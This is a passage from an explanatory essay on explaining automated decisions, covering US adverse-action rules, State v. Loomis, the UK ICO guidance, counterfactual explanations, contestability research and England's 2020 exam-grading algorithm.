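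Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it can't leave out a principal reason, even when the applicant won't see how the factor relates to repaying a loan. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

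The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The choice matters for our applicant. Suppose that people who only just pass at our lender earn 45 thousand on average, have lived at the same address for two years and have missed one payment, which gives them 560 points:

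| Input | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Gap | Average for those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | −10 | 90 | −10 |
| Years at address | 20 | 30 | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −20 | −60 | −40 | −40 |
| Total, with the starting 500 | 520 | 600 | −80 | 560 | −40 |

Missed payments are the top reason under both methods. But the lender could give "length of residence" as a reason only if it compared the applicant with the average for all applicants, because under the other method that input counts in the applicant's favour. Both notices would be accurate, so the rule leaves the lender some choice among true reasons, though it can't invent one. Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between attribution methods, and US regulators accepted it long before SHAP existed.

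The US rule is stricter about whether the stated reasons are true than about whether they help the applicant. A notice that said only "number of missed payments, income" would probably comply, but the applicant wouldn't learn how close they came to the pass mark or what they could change. The CJEU expects more, because the person must be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The US notice is more practical, because every lender can produce one cheaply and applicants don't have to go to court to find out what a "meaningful" explanation is.

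Regulators later applied the rule to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises US consumer lending, concluded that lenders may not base credit decisions on algorithms too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The circular, which is among the official documents closest to Rudin's position, also warns that post-hoc methods only approximate a model. A lender must therefore be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

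In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that a lender may not choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it doesn't describe the real one. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, the lender could not give "insufficient income" as the reason, even if people in that profession often earn little.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and withdrawing them changed neither. A lender that uses a neural network still has to give the specific, principal reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. The withdrawal removed the bureau's statement of what these requirements mean for AI, including its warning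 about post-hoc methods. A lender that relies on an unchecked approximation may therefore feel safer, but a court could still find that its reasons were wrong.

### A secret risk score in a Wisconsin court

Courts don't always require an explanation of the model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score whose calculation was secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with results from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis as high-risk, and the judge mentioned the results when sentencing him to six years in prison.

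Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program produced it. The company behind COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence, answering that Loomis could check the information that went into the score because it came from his own answers and public records of his offences.

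The judges did, however, bar sentencing courts from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must come with written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

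The Wisconsin judges therefore accepted three substitutes for an explanation of the model: a chance to check the inputs, a set of warnings, and a human judge's own reasons. Checking the inputs can expose a clerical error, but Loomis still couldn't find out whether the program gave some fact about him far too much weight. An interpretable model would expose that sort of mistake.

The warnings are less convincing. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a warning helped people when it pointed to the strange feature of a particular apartment. The warnings about COMPAS are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. A conscientious judge might ignore the score, but then including it would serve little purpose.

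Requiring independent reasons resembles Buijsman's proposal. But the insurance employees in Buijsman's example assess claims without AI advice, whereas a sentencing judge has already seen the score. The judge may sincerely give other reasons for a long sentence and still have been influenced by the words "high risk".

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the program worked and got few answers. Under the CJEU's later approach to trade secrets, the company would at least have had to show the court the information it wanted to protect. The two cases come from different areas of law, so the later one doesn't correct the earlier one. But CK got a stronger right to an explanation over a €10 phone contract than Loomis did over a prison sentence,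 which shows how much courts can differ on what explanation is sufficient.

### The UK regulator's six kinds of explanation

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, tried to turn the general idea of a meaningful explanation into practical advice. It published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament changed the law on automated decisions in 2025.

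The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. Each can cover the process, meaning how the organisation designed and runs the system, or the outcome, meaning what happened in a particular case. Our lender could apply them to the refused loan like this:

| Type | What it covers | What the lender could tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Two missed payments cost 80 points, and one fewer would have been enough |
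| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and who can review the decision | The name of the team that runs the scoring system, and how to reach an employee who can reconsider the refusal |
| Data | Which data the system used, and where they came from | The three inputs, and which company reported the missed payments |
| Fairness | How the organisation prevents bias | Whether the lender compares refusal rates for young people and recent immigrants, and what it found |
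| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How often people with similar scores fail to repay |
| Impact | How the organisation considered the effects on people | Whether the refusal could affect other applications |

Only the rationale explanation and part of the data explanation describe how the model reached its result. No post-hoc method could produce the rest, because that information is in the lender's records and procedures. The list therefore supports the human-factors view that explaining a decision involves much more than explaining a model. However, a lender with a black-box model would find the rationale hardest to supply.

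An applicant given all six explanations at once might read none of them, so the guidance recommends choosing which to put first and making the others available to anyone who wants them. The choice should depend on five factors: the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience.

Credit is a domain in which people expect reasons, and a refusal can have a serious impact, depending on the loan. The data factor covers, among other things, whether the data are biological, such as a scan, or social, describing how people live and behave. Our applicant's data are social. People can sometimes change their behaviour, so they are more likely to want to know what would alter the result. This makes the rationale more important, ideally given as counterfactuals. Urgency matters if the applicant will lose a house unless the money arrives this week, in which case the most useful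 information may be whom to call. The audience is a member of the public with no training in statistics, so the lender should avoid terms like "feature attribution".

On this reading, the lender should start with the rationale, the data and the person responsible. A regulator investigating the same formula would probably start with fairness and performance. The guidance's five factors help a lender ask sensible questions, but they don't settle the answers by themselves. Another careful lender could reasonably put fairness first for the applicant too, because living at an address for only a few years is common among young people.

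Some evidence supports the emphasis on context. Before writing the guidance, the regulator and the institute presented four uses of AI to two citizens' juries. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors generally cared more about accuracy than about explanations. Explanations mattered more to them for hiring and criminal justice. Their answers on medicine are close to Alex London's position, and their answers on hiring are close to Kate Vredenburgh's. However, the juries show what people want before anything has gone wrong, and a patient who has been passed over for a kidney may feel differently. Wanting an explanation also isn't evidence that having one helps.

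Under the guidance, organisations should use a black-box model only if they have considered the risks and can add tools that explain it well enough for the purpose. This is weaker than Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions, but it still means a lender has to think about explanations before choosing a model, when it is still easy to switch to a simpler one.

### Choosing an explanation in three steps

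In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) propose a method that also takes the cost of explanations into account. They combine law, economics and computer science, and work in three steps:

1. Describe the context: who the audience is, how people will use the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires.
2. Find out which technical tools are available, including post-hoc methods and models designed to be easier to explain.
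3. Choose how much to explain about the whole model and about each decision, after weighing the benefits against the costs.

A company that starts with the context knows what the explanation is for before it chooses a tool, whereas one that starts with tools may buy software that produces SHAP charts and only then look for someone to show them to. Even when a company starts with the context, it may find that no available tool can faithfully answer its question, in which case it would need a different model.

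If a lender uses a simple formula, anyone can work out the explanation for a decision from it. A lender with a neural network could find counterfactuals, which are changes to the application that would have changed the decision, but it would have to keep the applicant's data and the version of the model that made the decision. If it updated the model in May and the applicant complained in June, a test on the new version might give an answer that is true of that version but not of the one that made the decision.

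Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, including storing such records, losing accuracy and revealing trade secrets. They argue that an explanation is worthwhile for society only if its total benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and spends €3 explaining each refusal, or €30,000 in all. If 1% of the refusals result from errors in the applicants' data, and half of those applicants use the explanation to find the error and get it corrected, 50 people receive loans they should have had. The lender has spent €600 per corrected refusal, which seems cheap for a mortgage but expensive for a €200 loan.

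This calculation leaves out benefits that are harder to price, such as the chance to plan for a better application next year. Some people would also object to the whole approach. CK's phone contract was worth €10 a month, and an economist might doubt that it justified years of legal argument. The CJEU weighed her rights against trade secrets, but it didn't ask whether the benefits of her explanation would exceed its cost. If people have a right to an explanation, as Vredenburgh argues, a company can use the method to choose a good one but not to decide whether to give one.

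### A letter to the applicant

Suppose that our lender accepts this advice and that no employee was involved in the refusal. It might write:

> Our scoring system refused your application automatically. It used three facts: your income of 40 thousand, your four years at your current address, and two missed payments reported by your credit card company. You scored 520 points and needed 560. You would have reached 560 with one missed payment instead of two, 20 thousand more income, or eight more years at your address. If any of these facts is wrong, or there are special circumstances we should know about, you can call this number. An employee who can change the decision will look at your application again.

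The letter would probably satisfy the CJEU, because it shows which data the lender used and how changes in them would have altered the result. It contains more than US law requires, since the lender would mainly have to state the missed payments and perhaps the applicant's income. It covers the rationale and data explanations in the UK guidance and part of the responsibility explanation, and it could link to the other types.

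Some lenders would think the letter reveals too much, because it states the pass mark and an applicant could use it to calculate all three weights. In the EU, a lender that wanted to keep the weights secret could leave out some of the numbers, but if the applicant complained, it would have to show the withheld information to an authority or court.

The letter also doesn't explain why years at an address should count at all. The CJEU required an explanation of the principles the company applied, not a defence of them, and the US commentary allows reasons whose relevance is unclear to the applicant. Someone who thinks the criterion is unfair to people who have recently moved would have to rely on discrimination law, or on the fairness explanation that the UK regulator recommends.

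A lender with a neural network could write a similar letter, but keeping it both short and true would be harder, because the model might use two hundred inputs and the lender would have to choose which to mention. The lender could test each counterfactual on the model before sending the letter, so those sentences would be reliable. A sentence such as "the main reason was your missed payments" would be riskier, because it depends on the attribution method and the comparison group. The law requires the letter to be true, which limits what the lender can say in plain language, and the applicant could not tell if the lender ignored that limit.

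## Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

The lender's letter gives the applicant a number to call if any of the facts are wrong. If the credit card company reported one of the two missed payments by mistake, the lender should have approved the loan. To get that result, the applicant has to get through five steps:

| Step | What the applicant needs | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
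| Notice | To know that a scoring system refused the application | The institution |
| Reason | To know which facts counted against them | The model, and what the lender chooses to disclose |
| Evidence | Proof that a fact is wrong, and a way to see what the right one would change | Both, because it takes records and a rerun of the model |
| Reviewer | Someone with the authority to change the decision, and clear standards for doing so | The institution |
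| Remedy | A corrected record and a new decision | The institution |

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a similar sequence in which a challenge can fail at any stage. A lender may give a reason but no way to check it, a website may remove a post without offering an appeal, and a credit bureau may admit an error but never update the record. Even a perfect explanation method wouldn't provide a reviewer or a remedy. Having a reviewer also doesn't make up for a false explanation. If the lender blames income when the real reason was missed payments, the applicant will send payslips instead of checking the payment record.

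### True advice that the applicant cannot follow

The three counterfactuals in the letter are all true, but the applicant can't undo a missed payment that really happened, may be unable to raise their income by half, and can't wait eight years for a loan they need now.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that true counterfactuals can be poor advice, partly because they tacitly assume a person can change one input and leave the others alone. Suppose our applicant finds a job that pays 60 thousand in another city. The higher income adds 40 points, but moving resets their years at the same address to zero, which loses them 20 points. The new score is 540, so the lender refuses again, even though the applicant did what the letter suggested. If the applicant instead stays at the same address and gets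 a raise of 3 thousand every year, they gain 6 points a year for income and 5 for the address. After four years they score 564 and get the loan with an income of only 52 thousand.

Another assumption is that software can tell which change is smallest. To compare income with years, it needs an exchange rate, usually based on how much each input varies in the lender's data. If 5 thousand of income counts as much as one year, 20 thousand more income equals four years. That is a smaller change than eight more years, so the letter will recommend earning more. If 2 thousand counts as much as one year, the same 20 thousand equals ten years, and the letter will recommend staying put for eight more years. Neither rate reflects which change would be easier for this applicant.

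Advice that improves someone's credit score can also harm them in other ways. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person who needs a new job for its better health insurance and would be foolish to stay in the old one to look more stable to a lender.

The advice may also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. Some researchers therefore want the law to require lenders to approve anyone who makes the changes recommended in a counterfactual explanation. Lenders also usually decide the terms of a loan, and the changes that would get someone a loan at a high interest rate may differ from those that would get them a lower rate. A lender could choose to explain how to get whichever loan earns it more.

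Often several different changes would each have got an applicant the loan, and the lender usually chooses which to mention. It could choose better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade their privacy. It could instead describe several changes and let the applicant choose. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularized this kind of explanation, suggests that a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest change. Barocas and colleagues agree that offering several is promising, but expect companies to resist it because enough counterfactuals would reveal the model.

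This is good evidence for the human-factors view, because choosing the most useful of these faithful counterfactuals requires facts about the applicant that the formula doesn't contain.

### Advice versus grounds for a challenge

Even a well-chosen counterfactual may not help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. Advice on recourse takes the refusal as given and covers things people can change, so it can leave out characteristics such as race, sex or age, which are often involved in the grounds for contesting a decision.

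In one example, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job if he either had one more year of experience or were white. The first explanation is better advice, but only the second gives him grounds to demand a review. If the employer told him only about the extra year, the explanation would be true but would hide the discrimination.

Checking for such cases can take a lot of work, because protected characteristics have to be tested both individually and in combination. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only their race or only their sex would make no difference. Three protected characteristics require testing seven possible changes, and ten require 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

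Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence that is enough to overturn it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that standard explanations can't provide the second kind. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances. An applicant who presented this seemingly absurd result as proof that the model is broken would have shown at most that it makes errors in some cases similar to theirs, which is true of most models. The refusal itself could still be correct.

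Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that a fact is wrong, such as the payment wrongly recorded as missed by our applicant. Another is a relevant fact the model leaves out, such as that the applicant's employer collapsed in the month of both missed payments.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the training starts from, and 30 of them would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. The two groups can't both be right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

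The wrong fact is the strongest ground for a challenge, because the lender can correct it, rerun the model and see the result. The disagreement seems a better reason to review the refusal than to overturn it, since the refusal may still be more likely right than wrong. The employer's collapse helps only if a reviewer may consider facts outside the model. The lender decides whether to allow that, and a better explanation method wouldn't change it.

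### When the lender picks the explanation

A lender that expects a complaint may prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it, unlike a developer debugging a model, who wants to know the truth about it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's, because the explainer has too many explanations to choose from.

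Researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. On medical data, they trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person. A lender can therefore influence the explanation by choosing the model, the explanation method or its settings, and can defend each choice as reasonable. Disagreement between methods is a nuisance for data scientists, but an interested party can use it to hide unfair treatment without saying anything false. Martens and colleagues similarly warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability".

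Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners who can run the model themselves should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator who suspects discrimination, but they go a little too far in calling explanations useless at that point, because an examiner can check a counterfactual. If the lender tells the applicant that 20 thousand more income would have been enough, and a rerun with that income still produces a refusal, the examiner has shown that the explanation is false. This check can't catch a lender that picks a true but harmless explanation, which is the greater worry here.

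This is harder to do with an interpretable model, because anyone who has seen the lender's formula can work out the counterfactuals that the letter omits. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to such models, though they knew of no research testing these models where interests conflict.

Another solution is to let the affected person choose the questions. Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues all suggest allowing people a limited number of queries to the model, and Stewart works out a detailed scheme in which people would get up to 50 queries to the version that made the decision. In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring program with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer would then have to justify the difference.

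This would give Maria much better evidence than an explanation the employer had picked. But she has to suspect that her age matters before she can test it, and some people won't know what to try. Companies will also worry about their secrets, although 50 queries would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of inputs than about our lender's formula.

### Explanations and evidence in 168 legal cases

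Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and compared the quality of the explanations with whether the people affected got access to evidence, such as the system's inputs and outputs. The table shows how many of the resolved cases succeeded:

| Explanation given | With access to evidence | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
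| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with evidence nearly always won their challenges, whether or not they had a good explanation. The four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

These figures don't show that access to evidence helps people win. Lawyers may turn down clients who have no evidence, and judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart accepts that the data can't establish a cause. The coding makes the problem worse. Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted borderline cases as having some access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, but people who can do that already have a stronger case. The finding about explanations is more informative because it comes from comparing cases that all had access. However, almost all of those cases succeeded, so explanations could not have raised the success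 rate much.

Six of the failures were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart counts them as having full access and blames Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The US Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds. But all six failed because of liability law, and a better explanation of the algorithm wouldn't have changed that.

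### What people consider fair

Most people who are refused a loan never go to court, so it also matters how explanations and appeals affect ordinary applicants. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose bank has rejected an application for a holiday or home loan. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human helped oversee the decisions, and whether Kim could appeal.

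Explanations made people rate the bank's information as much fairer, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors didn't explain. The right to appeal made people rate the procedure as fairer, accounting for 14%. Ratings of the procedure predicted how fair people considered the process overall better than ratings of the information did.

Even so, an appeal didn't convince people that Kim had a say, so a formal right to object apparently isn't enough if people doubt that anyone will listen. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal.

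In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), 223 people read about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed to them, possibly because the human in the story dealt only with cases where the AI was unsure. They did consider a human working with AI more capable and better-intentioned than AI alone, and those who considered the decision-maker more capable also tended to rate the process as fairer.

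Both experiments used invented scenarios, so the participants had nothing to lose. They also measured only whether a process seemed fair, and a bank could raise its fairness ratings by adding explanations and an appeal form without correcting any mistakes. In an earlier set of experiments, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles, whereas a real applicant usually sees only one.

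The UK financial regulator's experiment came closer to testing whether people can spot a wrong decision. The overview that helped people challenge flawed logic made them worse at noticing incorrect data. That is worrying because incorrect data gives an applicant the strongest grounds for a reversal. For example, an applicant might argue well about a lender's formula but not notice that their record wrongly shows a missed payment.

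People affected by AI decisions also want help from other people. In 21 interviews with people who had rented out their homes, Yurrita found that they wanted someone to help them make sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used a statistical method to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For classes of more than about 15, the method ignored the teachers' grades and combined their ranking with the school's past results:

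share of students getting a grade = past share at the school + r × (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

The predictions came from exams the students had taken when they were younger, and r is the proportion of students with those results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A, and the earlier exam results predict 12% for this year's students and 8% for the past ones. If everyone has results on record, r is 1 and the share of this year's students who get an A is 10 + 12 − 8 = 14%. In a class of 50, the top seven students in the ranking get an A. Ofqual then made some national adjustments.

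Ofqual's grading model was easier to follow than most models that affect so many people. Ofqual outlined the method in advance and published the details on results day, 13 August, in a report of more than 300 pages. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than those the teachers had submitted. Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave them their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

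The explanation was faithful, but it gave most students nothing to contest. A student's grade depended heavily on the results of earlier students at the same school, so even a brilliant student had little chance of a top grade at a school that had rarely produced one. Students couldn't appeal directly. Schools could appeal for them, mainly over wrong data or procedural mistakes, but not over the teachers' ranking. No reviewer was responsible for looking at the years of schoolwork that students had as evidence.

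*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who contest a decision also need to know why an organisation built and used the system. Ofqual had said it used its algorithm because teachers' grades were too generous and would have made 2020's results far higher than other years'. Many people understood this and still thought it unfair to lower individual students' grades for that reason. Like the objection to counting years at an address, their objection was about justification, so more detail about the method couldn't settle it.

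A supporter of the machine learning view could reply that disclosure made the protest possible. Because the method was public, critics could show that it relied more on teachers' generous grades in small classes, which favoured private schools because they have more small classes. If the method had been secret, critics might have suspected a bias but would have struggled to explain it. This is a strong argument for publishing how such systems work. But many students didn't need the report to know that something was wrong, because they could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected.

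The remedy came from politics, not an appeals process. In Stewart's collection, the only people who succeeded without access to evidence also won through political pressure. California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits while trying to stop fraud, and it gave way after public outcry and pressure from lawmakers. Hundreds of thousands of English students got their results on the same morning and could compare them, but someone who is refused a loan usually doesn't know who else the lender has turned down.
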